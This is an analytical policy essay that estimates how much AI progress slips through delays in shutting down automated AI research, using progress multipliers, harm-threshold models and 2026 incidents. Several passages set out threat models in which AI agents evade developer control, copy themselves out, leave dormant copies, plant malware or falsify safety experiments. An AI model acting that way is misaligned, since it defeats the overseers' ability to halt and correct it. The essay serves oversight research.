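The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the one before, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. One estimate puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The median starts from a measured value of 1.4 for image-recognition software, which is raised to 4 because better software also makes models more capable. It is then lowered in three steps, mostly because the stock of chips would no longer be growing. Slightly different adjustments would put the median below 1.

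The distance to the limits of software is how much software can improve before no further gains are possible. The estimated range is 6 to 16 factors of ten, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. The returns fall steadily as software approaches the limit.

The rule that links one doubling to the next is

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p measures how much extra parallel labour helps and is about 0.3 on their median assumptions. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so an eightfold initial speed-up would bring the doubling time down to about 11 days. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes about 3 percent less time than the last. With r at 3.6 it takes 14 percent less, and with r at 0.4 it takes 37 percent more. On the median values, therefore, most of the speed comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop mostly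 keeps progress from slowing down for a while.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with parameters drawn from these ranges. The table gives the resulting probability of each outcome and the average progress multiplier it implies.

| Progress, at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% (multiplier of 3 or more) | about 40% (9 or more) |
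| At least 10 years | about 20% (10 or more) | about 10% (30 or more) |

The four-month figures matter more for a shutdown than the yearly averages, because a shutdown delay is shorter than a few months. Davidson and Houlden think sustaining a thirtyfold pace for a whole year would require a major shift in how people build AI, but in their model there is a real chance of reaching that pace over a few months.

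All these probabilities assume that the developer has fully automated its research and never slows down to let people understand the results, check safety or look at legal risks. Real developers would probably slow down for some of these reasons, which biases the figures upward. The assumption of a fixed stock of chips biases them downward, because companies keep buying more. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

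### Whether computing power would hold progress back

The model's most disputed assumption is how well labour can replace chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, which the model uses, enough extra labour can always make up for a fixed stock of chips, although each addition helps less than the one before. Below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research output no matter how much labour is added.

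A standard formula from economics shows how much depends on this:

pace of software progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour and C is computing power, both starting at 1, and the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The next table changes only the elasticity and keeps Davidson and Houlden's other median values. Full automation means their 900-fold increase in labour, which counts as about 230-fold after adjusting for duplicated work.

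| Elasticity | Software pace with 4 times the labour | Software pace at full automation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 15 | none |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |

The three assumptions give nearly the same result with four times the labour, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in March, but their results differ by a factor of more than seven at full automation. We therefore cannot use data from 2026 to tell whether there will be a severe shortage of chips, even if METR's estimate is exactly right. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year, but there could be a limit just beyond that which cannot yet be detected.

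There are good reasons to expect an elasticity below 1. Some results appear only in large models, and an experiment the size of a frontier training run needs the same number of chips no matter how good its designer is. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose view Davidson and Houlden discuss, doubt that a software intelligence explosion could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If they are right, the multiplier could still be high, but the speedup would end early.

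Other evidence suggests that chips matter less than Davidson and Houlden assume. The AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. The researchers expected to progress only 40 percent more slowly, while the square-root formula in the table predicts 68 percent. However, they were imagining fewer chips and the same number of colleagues. That differs from having hundreds of times as many colleagues compete for the same chips, which nobody has experienced.

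Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland address the dispute with a thought experiment about slow corporations, in which an AI company has the usual number of chips but only a thirtieth of the usual researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of the usual speed. If that company would progress far more slowly than a real one, labour evidently matters a great deal, and moving from a real company to an automated one should bring a comparably large gain.

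The slow company's large slowdown doesn't show that automation would produce an equally large speedup. At an elasticity of 1, the slow company progresses 15 times more slowly than a real one and the automated company 15 times faster, as the argument implies. At an elasticity of 0.5, the slow company is more than 100 times slower, but the automated one is only twice as fast, because a company that badly needs labour when it has very little can have no use for more once it has plenty. A defender of the argument could reply that it would be a strange coincidence if today's companies were right at the point where more labour stops helping much. It might not be much of a coincidence, because a well-run company splits its budget between researchers and chips so that neither is badly short.

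The argument is stronger against the view that labour hardly matters even now. Evidence from 2026 also counts against that view, because progress at Anthropic sped up and METR did not attribute the speedup to faster growth in computing power.

### Forecasts since AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, gave a different speed-up for each stage of AI ability. Davidson and Houlden report that its breakdown of the sources of speed-up multiplied the pace of software progress alone by 5 for a superhuman coder and by 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. The scenario allowed eight months between the superhuman coder and a superintelligent AI researcher, and five more until AI was superintelligent at everything. Davidson and Houlden roughly convert this to ten years of progress in 13 months, and their own model gave about a 20 percent chance of faster progress.

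Those figures were forecasts made when there was little to measure. By November 2026 the same group had METR's estimate, and Lifland and colleagues found that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so much acceleration by that date had been less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. They now think AI that could replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By "replace" they mean that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

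Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave 2027. Extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The agreement between methods is weak evidence because METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecast, and every part of the forecast that starts from METR's figure of 1.7 is subject to the uncertainty in that figure. If the true figure were 1.3, the results would be much less surprising. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it warned of possible modelling errors.

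Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the evidence from the companies very differently. Naam compared the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80 percent success rate, with the lengths that popular forecasts imply. Extrapolations from METR's tests of task length were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100 for both. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October.

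This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on task length, including parts of AI 2027. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate of acceleration, which is based on the scores of finished models. Agents can speed up a laboratory by doing many short tasks, even if they rarely complete a long one. But if agents keep failing at long and messy work, people will have to keep doing it, and Amdahl's law will limit the multiplier for longer than Lifland and colleagues expect.

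### Low, middle and high multipliers

Three cases cover most of what the evidence supports about how fast progress would be at a developer where AI did most of the research, since nobody can give a single number.

| Case | Progress multiplier | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | Chips, or steps that people keep for themselves, absorb most of the gain |
| Middle | 5 | Labour replaces chips fairly well, and progress neither accelerates nor slows much after the first jump |
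| High | 30, for some months | Labour replaces chips well, returns stay high, and software is still far from its limits |

The low case is only slightly above the 1.6-fold speedup that METR's figures imply for 2026. The speedup should be at least somewhat larger than that when AI leads most of the work instead of a quarter of it, unless METR's estimate is too high. A severe chip shortage could still keep it close to 2.

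The middle case follows from Forethought's median. If the half of progress that comes from software speeds up eightfold and the half that comes from more computing power continues at its old rate, the total is 4.5 times the reference pace. The five researchers who considered full automation gave almost the same answer, but both estimates come through Forethought, so they are weaker support than two independent estimates would be.

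The high case is a multiplier of 30, or ten years of progress in four months. Davidson and Houlden give that outcome about a 10 percent chance, but they assume complete automation and no deliberate slowing, so the real chance is lower. Higher multipliers are conceivable, such as the 417 in AI 2027, but that figure is for software alone and assumes a large number of very fast AI researchers, each as capable as the best human one. A multiplier that high also leaves almost no room for a slow step anywhere. Even at 30, steps that still ran at their old speed could take up no more than about 3 percent of the time the research originally took, so people could no longer be reviewing most of the work.

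## How much progress a given delay lets through

At a multiplier of 30, each day of delay lets through a month of progress at the pace human researchers would manage alone, so a three-day delay lets through about three months. The same delay lets through 15 days of progress in the middle case, with a multiplier of 5, and six days in the low case, with a multiplier of 2. These figures come from multiplying assumed speeds and delays. They are not published forecasts, and no developer has released data that could be used to test them.

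### Constant speed

With a steady multiplier m and a delay of length D, the progress let through is

P = m × D

where P counts days at the reference pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give some reason to start with a constant m. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. On their rough calibration, each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual gain since coding agents appeared at about 9 percent. They also find that it has been rising, so a developer whose AI did most of the research might already be past the threshold.

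| Delay | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 10 | m = 30 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 5 hours | 15 hours | 2.1 days |
| 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 18 hours | 1.9 days | 5.6 days | 19 days |
| 9 hours | 9 hours | 1.5 days | 3.8 days | 11 days | 38 days |
| 3 days | 3 days | 12 days | 30 days | 90 days | 300 days |
| 12 days | 12 days | 48 days | 120 days | 360 days | 1,200 days |

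Most of the delays come from the events of 2026: OpenAI's half-hour for checking an alarm, the waits for the Fable letter and cut-off, and the twelve days from when the agents returned to the internet until OpenAI blocked the evaluation.

The column for 4 is slightly below the middle case. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* gives only 2.1 for full automation without a software intelligence explosion, which would halve the figures in that column. The column for 100 is well above the high case and shows the results if even that case is too low.

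A long delay at a moderate research speed can let through as much progress as a short delay at an extreme one. A three-day delay lets through three months of progress at a multiplier of 30, and so does an 18-day delay at a multiplier of 5. So even people who doubt that research will ever run 30 times faster have a reason to care about delay, particularly when a danger can go unnoticed for weeks.

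The formula also applies to the time before anyone decides to stop. At a multiplier of 10, a laboratory makes about six minutes of progress in the 35 seconds that OpenAI's Control Room needs to cut off a job. It would make 115 days of progress in the eleven and a half days that the agents spent back on the internet before the July 19 alert.

### How long a delay is tolerable

Turned round, the formula gives the longest delay that keeps progress within a chosen limit:

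longest tolerable delay = progress limit ÷ m

Suppose the limit is seven days of progress.

| Progress multiplier | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 days |
| 4 | 42 hours |
| 10 | 17 hours |
| 30 | 5.6 hours |
| 100 | 1.7 hours |

The roughly 26 hours from Amazon's warning to the Fable cut-off would stay within the limit up to a multiplier of about 6.5. At a multiplier of 30, the four hours and twenty minutes the government took to produce its letter would leave an hour and a quarter for everything else. At 100, OpenAI's two half-hours for raising and checking an alarm would take more than half the available time.

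Seven days is an arbitrary limit. A better one would depend on how close the developer is to building a model with a dangerous ability. If testers thought it was three months of ordinary progress away, the limit would be about 90 days of such progress, and the delay could last three days even at a multiplier of 30. But such estimates are rough. If the true distance might be anywhere from one to six months, the tolerable delay at that multiplier is anywhere from one to six days, and a cautious planner has to assume one day.

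Uncertainty about the multiplier causes a similar problem. Suppose a planner gives the low and middle cases a 45 percent chance each and the high case 10 percent. The average multiplier is then 6.15, with almost half of it coming from the high case. At that average, a 27-hour delay would meet the seven-day limit, but in the high case it would let through 34 days of progress. To meet the limit in the high case too, the planner would have to cut the delay to 5.6 hours, and most of that haste would probably prove unnecessary.

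### Acceleration during the delay

If AI systems are improving the systems that do the research, the multiplier may rise while people are still trying to stop them. Suppose it starts at m₀ and doubles every d days. After t days it has reached m₀ × 2^(t/d), and adding up the progress from the start of the delay to its end gives

P = m₀ × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(D/d) − 1)

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The table uses a starting multiplier of 10 that doubles every 30 days.

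| Delay | Progress at constant speed | Progress with acceleration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 3.75 days | 3.77 days | 0.4% |
| 3 days | 30 days | 31 days | 4% |
| 14 days | 140 days | 165 days | 18% |
| 60 days | 600 days | about 1,300 days | 116% |

Acceleration hardly matters over hours or a few days. When the delay is much shorter than the doubling time, the extra progress, compared with progress at a constant speed, is about 35 percent of the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. A delay a tenth as long as the doubling time therefore lets through about 3.5 percent more progress. Someone planning for a stop within a day can consider only the starting speed, but someone who expects two months of argument needs to account for acceleration too.

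If there is an explosion, the pace of software progress could plausibly double in thirty days. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the pace would double each time software itself has doubled about five times. At their median starting point, software improves eight times as fast as before, so those five doublings would take about six weeks. A faster start would shorten this proportionally. If the half of progress that comes from added computing power continued at its old rate, software would have to improve about 19 times as fast for overall progress to be 10 times as fast. The pace of software progress would then double in less than three weeks.

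Those figures assume high returns to research. With every parameter at Davidson and Houlden's median, returns drop below the level needed for acceleration after seven or eight doublings of software. Under their rule, the pace of progress would peak after about twelve weeks, only a sixth above where it started. A 60-day delay would let through about 7 percent more progress than the constant-speed formula gives, rather than more than twice as much. The constant-speed formula is therefore a reasonable default even for long delays, unless there is evidence that an explosion is under way.

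Acceleration might also be real but short. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. One of their examples is the efficiency of the low-level programs that run on the chips. If these programs already reach 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency, research can at most double it. Similarly, if training requires two equally expensive processes and AI makes only one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 45 percent, and further work on that process gains very little. During a spurt, a delay of a few days would let through more progress than the year's average multiplier implies, but assuming that the spurt's speed lasts through a delay of several months would overstate the progress.

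### Stops that leave some research running

So far the arithmetic has assumed that progress drops to zero at the end of the delay. If part of the research continues, then

P = m × (D + s × T)

where s is the share of the earlier pace that survives the stop and T is how long it survives. Take a laboratory with a multiplier of 10 that needs three days to stop most of its work but leaves a tenth of the pace running for another 30 days. The three days let through 30 days of progress, and the remnant lets through another 30. A small leak that lasts long enough can thus cost as much as the whole of the original delay, and a faster shutdown does nothing about it.

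After OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power that Astra-class models lost, which gives some idea of how large the surviving share can be. Based on the percentages that OpenAI published, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads concerned. They lost 15 percent of the total and other models gained 13 percent of it, so the total fell by only about 2 percent.

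Computing power is not progress, though, and a chip that moves from the best model to an older one probably contributes less. How much less determines the result:

| Value of a chip used for other models, relative to Astra | Share of the earlier pace that survives |
|---|---|
| Equal | 98% |
| Half | 86% |
| A quarter | 73% |
| Nothing | 41% |

The last row covers only work on Astra, which fell by 59 percent but did not stop. The other rows are probably a little high, because researchers who lose their first choice of experiment move to their second, and because rearranging the work takes time that chip counts do not include. With a half-value chip, a laboratory with a multiplier of 10 would still make 8.6 days of progress per day after such a restriction.

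The data cover a single week and only reinforcement learning workloads. The baseline is also unusual, because most of the Astra-class computing between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test new safety and security measures. If a halt covered all models, the chips could not be reassigned to other research. For narrower restrictions, OpenAI concludes that discussions about pacing AI should also cover what happens to the freed computing power.

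A ban on large training runs would leave even more room for substitution. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If the division is still similar, a developer could keep using 90 percent of its research computing power as before and move the remainder to experiments. Losing the finished models would greatly affect what it can sell or deploy, but would have much less effect on what it can learn during a delay of days or weeks.

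### Why averages can mislead

A multiplier of 10 means ten days of progress per day on average over a long period. In any particular three days, the laboratory might achieve almost nothing or make a discovery worth a year of progress.

Past progress was very uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much different changes in method reduced the computing power needed to train language models. At the scale of computing used in 2023, the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the measured gain. A better rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. These shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, so a fourfold gain counts twice as much as a twofold one. Most of the other innovations improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

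A small example shows what such lumps do to a short delay. Suppose that all progress comes from discoveries worth 60 days each, which arrive at random, and that the multiplier is 10. A three-day delay still lets through 30 days on average, but it never lets through exactly 30:

| Discoveries during the three days | Chance | Progress let through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0 |
| One | 30% | 60 days |
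| Two or more | 9% | 120 days or more |

In most cases the delay would do no harm, and an official who had seen three or four slow shutdowns without consequence might conclude that delay was harmless. If discoveries are bigger and rarer, even fewer delays do harm, but those that do are more harmful. If discoveries are small and frequent, the results stay close to the average, and the simple formula describes a typical delay well.

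Real progress may be smoother from week to week than this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes sudden, large and broad improvements in algorithms as rare, though it adds that the evidence is very limited and cannot rule them out. It also notes that a breakthrough may take time to have an effect, because some innovations show their full value only at large scale and developers have to adapt them to existing hardware and software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that, at small scales, all the tested innovations together improved efficiency only about eightfold, far less than estimates for the largest models. The transformer's enormous share of the total efficiency gain therefore built up over years, as developers trained bigger models.

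Even so, an idea found during the delay can remain useful after the halt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a better training algorithm can go straight into the next pre-training run, and that a more efficient way of running models lowers their cost immediately. If agents found a way to run models with half the computing power on the first day of a three-day delay, the laboratory could run twice as many agents on the same chips for the remaining two days. One innovation can also change the pace of progress for much longer. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, although the change may be confined to tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and programming.

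Training runs also make progress lumpy, because a model usually becomes much more useful once its training is complete. Developers plan the largest runs as separate projects with start dates. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. A shutdown order that arrived before the start date would prevent the entire run, while one that arrived a day before the end might prevent almost none of it.

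If a developer does one run after another and the decision to halt comes at a random moment, the chance that a run finishes during the delay is the delay's length divided by the run's length. Epoch AI estimated that one older OpenAI run took 90 to 165 days. For a run of that length, the chance is about 2 to 3 percent with a three-day delay and 7 to 13 percent with a twelve-day delay.

Faster research would raise these chances. In one version of their model, Davidson and Houlden assume that training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, because slow training would otherwise become a bottleneck. If software progress became 10 times faster and training sped up to match, the same run would last 9 to 16.5 days. It would then have an 18 to 33 percent chance of finishing during a three-day delay, and at least a 73 percent chance of finishing during a twelve-day delay. The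 chance that at least one run finishes during the delay would be higher for a developer with several under way.

However, the decision to halt is more likely to come soon after a new model is tested than at a random moment. People tend to become alarmed when they find that the model can do something unexpected, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. By then the run that produced the model is finished or nearly so, and the next may be weeks away, which lowers the chance that another large run ends during the delay. But researchers are also just starting to use their most capable model at that point, so the multiplier may be higher during the delay than in any earlier measurement.

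### Advance notice and the incentive to rush

The formulas also assume that learning of a halt does not change how a developer behaves. If the halt takes effect at a known time, a developer that does not want to stop has a strong incentive to do as much research as possible before then. No AI developer has yet faced such a deadline for its research, so how strongly one would react is a matter of judgement.

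It could, for example, move chips from customers to research. Under the square-root formula for labour and chips, doubling the computing power available for experiments makes software progress about 1.4 times as fast. Three days of notice at a multiplier of 10 would then let through about 42 days of progress instead of 30. This increase is smaller than the difference between a multiplier of 10 and one of 30, and nobody can yet rule out a multiplier of 30 in advance.

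Choosing what to do first could matter more than working faster. A laboratory normally spreads its effort over many projects, some of which will not produce results for months. With three days left before the shutdown, it could drop those projects and run only the experiments most likely to produce something it can keep. It could also end a long training run early and accept a slightly worse model. A run with only a 3 percent chance of finishing during the delay would then be nearly certain to produce a usable result. Progress that depends on a few large steps is easier to bring forward than progress made up of thousands of small ones.

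Some of this progress would come at the expense of later work. If the halt lasted two weeks, the developer would then return to the projects it had dropped, and the rush would have changed the order of its work more than the total. If the halt lasted a year, everything completed before the deadline would be extra progress. Notice therefore allows the most extra progress before the longest halts, which are also the ones a government would find hardest to impose without warning.

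An order that takes effect at once removes the deadline, but a developer may still see the order coming. If the conditions for a halt are public and a laboratory's own tests show that it is close to meeting them, it has the same reason to hurry and may have weeks to do so. How much progress this adds depends on whether the developer wants to avoid the halt. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for ways to slow down together, and a company that expected its rivals to stop at the same time would have less to gain from a final rush.

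## Whether progress made during the delay does lasting harm

Premise 3 is that progress made during the delay is harmful or hard to undo. Testing it requires a measure of harm separate from the amount of progress, because thirty days of AI progress could end with the theft of a dangerous model or with results that nobody ever reads.

The harm from a shutdown delay is how much worse things turn out than if the research had stopped when the order was given. Damage from before the order does not count, because a faster shutdown could not have prevented it. Benefits from the delay do count, so a delay that mainly produced a better way to catch misbehaving models would be better than no delay.

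### One developer, three shapes of harm

Suppose a developer's research runs at 10 times the normal pace. Its leaders order a halt as soon as they decide on one, but the research takes three days to stop. During those three days, it makes as much progress as it would in 30 days at the normal pace.

The harm might be proportional to the progress made during the delay. If the people who patch software and prepare other defences need a day of work for each day of AI progress, the delay puts them 30 days further behind. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of problem "adaptation lag". The lag need not be permanent, because defenders can catch up if the halt lasts long enough.

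Harm could instead jump at a threshold. Suppose the agents need 20 more days of progress to build a model that can evade its developer's control, and they make that progress in the two days after the shutdown order. Stopping them within a day and a half would have prevented all of the harm, while cutting a ten-day shutdown to three days would have prevented none of it. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 300 days of progress, a three-day delay, which allows 30 days of progress, has a 10 percent chance of crossing it. Halving the delay halves that chance, so a planner who does not know where the threshold lies should treat expected harm as proportional to the delay, even though the actual harm is all or nothing.

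Theft also causes a jump, but its likelihood depends more on how long the systems stay on than on how fast research moves. Each extra day gives a thief, or an AI agent trying to copy itself out, more time to succeed. Faster research mainly makes the stolen model more capable. Clymer and colleagues warn that a leaked system might keep improving itself and become extremely dangerous only months or years later.

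Finally, the delay might do no harm. If the developer seals the agents' new models, code and experimental logs unread, and nobody ever uses them, the delay has only wasted some electricity and computing time.

| Shape of harm | Three-day delay | Delay of a day and a half |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to progress | Defenders fall 30 days behind | Defenders fall 15 days behind |
| Threshold after 20 days of progress | Full harm | None |
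| Threshold after 10 days of progress | Full harm | Full harm |
| Results never used | None | None |

How bad a jump would be depends on whether people could recover from it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". A rogue model confined to known data centres would probably be in the first group. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutting down such a model relatively straightforward technically, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers.

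### Urgency without estimates

Recent writers on halts often assume that there is a point after which a halt comes too late, but do not estimate how close it is. Barnett and Scher write that if people press the off switch too late, "humanity loses", and they leave it to future research to locate any "points of no return". Barnett, Scher and Abecassis list emergency shutdown measures without saying how quickly each would have to work. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress think tank, cannot rule out jumps in ability as large as the one with Anthropic's Mythos "every week or day", but they do not estimate how much harm a day's delay would then do.

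Press and policy commentary can be less precise. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark comparing the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The lack of a brake is a good reason to build one, but the comparison doesn't show whether a shutdown has to take effect within an hour or a week. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* predicts that innovation will speed up "from months to literally seconds", which is hard to reconcile with training runs that last for weeks.

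*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is about pacing development, not shutdown delay, but its figures can be used to work out a cost of delay. It uses a scenario based on judgements from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In this scenario, a developer takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The chance that humans irreversibly lose control along the way is 75 percent. The hazard, which is the rate at which this catastrophe strikes, rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over the 18 months.

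At those rates, a three-day delay carries about a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe at the start of the period and an 11 percent chance at the end. The risk rises roughly 250-fold because research becomes 28 times faster over the period and each unit of progress becomes nine times as dangerous. Harm in this scenario therefore rises faster than progress, but without a sudden jump at any point.

The calculated risk depends heavily on the scenario's magnitudes, which Gan calls judgements rather than estimates. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of only 5 to 10 percent. If the overall chance were 10 percent instead of 75, the last three days would carry a risk of about 0.9 percent. The contrast between early and late delays would stay the same, because it comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

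### What people can undo

Whether harm lasts depends on what the delay leaves behind.

| Left behind by the delay | Can people undo it? | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained models | Yes, by deleting or sealing the weights | Finding every copy |
| Changed code and permissions | Yes, by restoring an earlier version | A backup that the agents could not alter |
| Methods that people have learned | No | How many people know them, and whether they share them |
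| Leaked or stolen weights | No | Who has them, and what hardware they need |
| Actions in the outside world | No, though people can repair some of the damage | What the agents did, and to whom |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. As long as every copy is on the developer's own machines, the developer can undo the training by deleting them all. Finding every copy can be hard, and OpenAI missed one in July 2026. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI working against its operators may leave dormant copies on other devices, and that lifting the containment before removing them would bring back the original threat.

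Methods are harder to take back because a useful idea may fit in a sentence. Automation helps a little, since agents can produce a month's worth of results in three days and people may read hardly any of them. If a method is recorded only in the agents' logs, the developer can seal those logs. But a researcher who has understood a much cheaper way to train models cannot forget it on command. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis warn that it becomes very difficult to prevent the use of critical insights once malicious actors or the public have them.

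### Restoring the state at the moment of the order

A government could require a developer to restore the code, permissions and models it had when the order arrived, and to seal everything newer. This would cancel nearly all of the lasting harm from the 30 days of progress if all the results had stayed on the developer's own machines and nobody had learned much from them. It could even undo the crossing of a threshold, as long as the new model was able to evade control but had not yet done so.

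Restoration would also set the developer back only briefly, because agents that made 30 days of progress in three days could redo it in about three days once research resumed. For the same reason, restoration protects against the lost results only while the halt lasts. Anyone who thinks those results are dangerous in themselves would also have to restrict what the developer may research afterwards.

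Some harm would remain because restoring the systems cannot retrieve a stolen model or reverse a break-in at another company such as Hugging Face. Restoration can also bring back an older problem. Clymer and colleagues describe how agents could plant malware in a developer's infrastructure or falsify safety experiments, in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert". If agents had compromised the systems 12 days before the order, a copy made at the moment of the order would contain the compromise. The developer would have to restore a copy at least 12 days older and lose another 120 days of progress, and might not know that it needed to.

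Sealing the new material is therefore safer than deleting it, because investigators may need it to find out what happened. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that when inadequate safeguards cause losses, operators should audit everything the AI did under those safeguards before restarting it. Sealing also lets the developer recover its work if the halt was a mistake. However, a sealed model can still be stolen, and a developer that has lost a month's lead will be tempted to look at what it sealed.

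All of this depends on preparation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also requires that AI systems be deployed in ways that allow a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. Company policies can be much less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Meta with a clear commitment to pause development if it cannot control a critical risk, but asks for more detail on how Meta would stop the work and contain the risk in the meantime.

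### When late detection matters more

Shortening the shutdown gains little if the danger has gone unnoticed for weeks. Suppose the developer's agents had been working on something dangerous for 30 days before anyone found out, and the shutdown then took three days. At a multiplier of 10, the agents would make 330 days of progress. An instant shutdown would have reduced that by 9 percent, to 300 days.

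This objection is sound when harm builds up steadily, and even stronger when the research crossed a threshold before anyone noticed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires detection and intervention together to take less time than the AI needs for any safety-relevant action. By that standard, a fast shutdown cannot make up for slow detection. Governments are especially likely to learn late. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues noted that the American and British AI institutes had no way to track models used inside companies, and they recommended that developers quickly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks.

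The objection fails when the warning comes before the harm. If tests show that the next model will probably be able to evade control, and leaders order a halt before the agents build it, little or no harm has occurred yet, and whether any does depends on the shutdown delay. Detection can also make the remaining time more dangerous. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI deliberately undermining human control will adapt to the response, so it may use three days of warning to copy itself elsewhere.

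Developers can both speed up shutdown and improve detection. OpenAI can already cut off a tracked job within seconds, while its monitoring uses a substantial amount of computing power. Developers that can already stop jobs quickly should probably spend any additional money on detection.

### A few days before a pause of years

Barnett and Scher divide a halt into an emergency response, a pause of months to years, and a moratorium that could last for decades. Another proposal from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), warns that even five years "might not be enough". A three-day delay looks trivial next to these periods, because the thirty days of progress made during it is less than 2 percent of what the same developer would achieve in five years at the reference pace.

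If harm is proportional and the halt actually lasts for years, the delay matters little, because defenders have plenty of time to make up 30 days. It matters more before a two-week halt, which would end before they had caught up.

However, even a long halt cannot undo the crossing of a threshold before it began, and the MIRI proposal says that development must stop before anyone has trained dangerous systems. Gan likewise points out that a later pause cannot undo an earlier breach of a limit on monthly risk. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the developer moves its research chips to safety work. By about month 16 or 17, even such a pause begins to add risk, because the current model is already dangerous and stays in use. A halt that also ended the use of that model would avoid much of this extra risk.

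*Slowing AI*, a series of forum posts on how to slow AI development, argues that time is more valuable when developers are close to dangerous systems. Supporters of a long pause could take this as a reason to save their effort for that period, but a three-day delay in shutdown would also do the most damage then.

Better algorithms found during a short delay could do lasting harm even if a long halt follows. The MIRI proposal relies partly on limiting computing hardware, and it notes that more efficient algorithms could compensate for those limits. If such an algorithm leaked during the delay, it would weaken the halt for as long as the halt lasted, so a longer halt would give people more time to exploit it.

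### Faster safety research

Automated research also speeds up AI safety research. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the performance gap between the weak and strong models in roughly a week. AI agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. A three-day delay might therefore produce a useful safety result as well as a more dangerous model.

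That result reduces the harm from the delay only if someone needs it during the halt. If capability research never resumes, nobody needs a way to control more advanced models. If it does resume, the agents can usually do the same safety work first. The objection is strongest when the result would help diagnose the problem that caused the halt, or protect people from systems already in use.

Even if safety research done during the delay is useful, letting all research continue is a poor way to get it. Gan's scenario favours stopping capability research and moving the chips to safety research, and Fist and Khan propose a similar shift towards safety, defence and useful applications. Such a shift would be difficult to enforce. As Gan acknowledges, safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and a broad exemption could let much capability research continue under the label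 of safety. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

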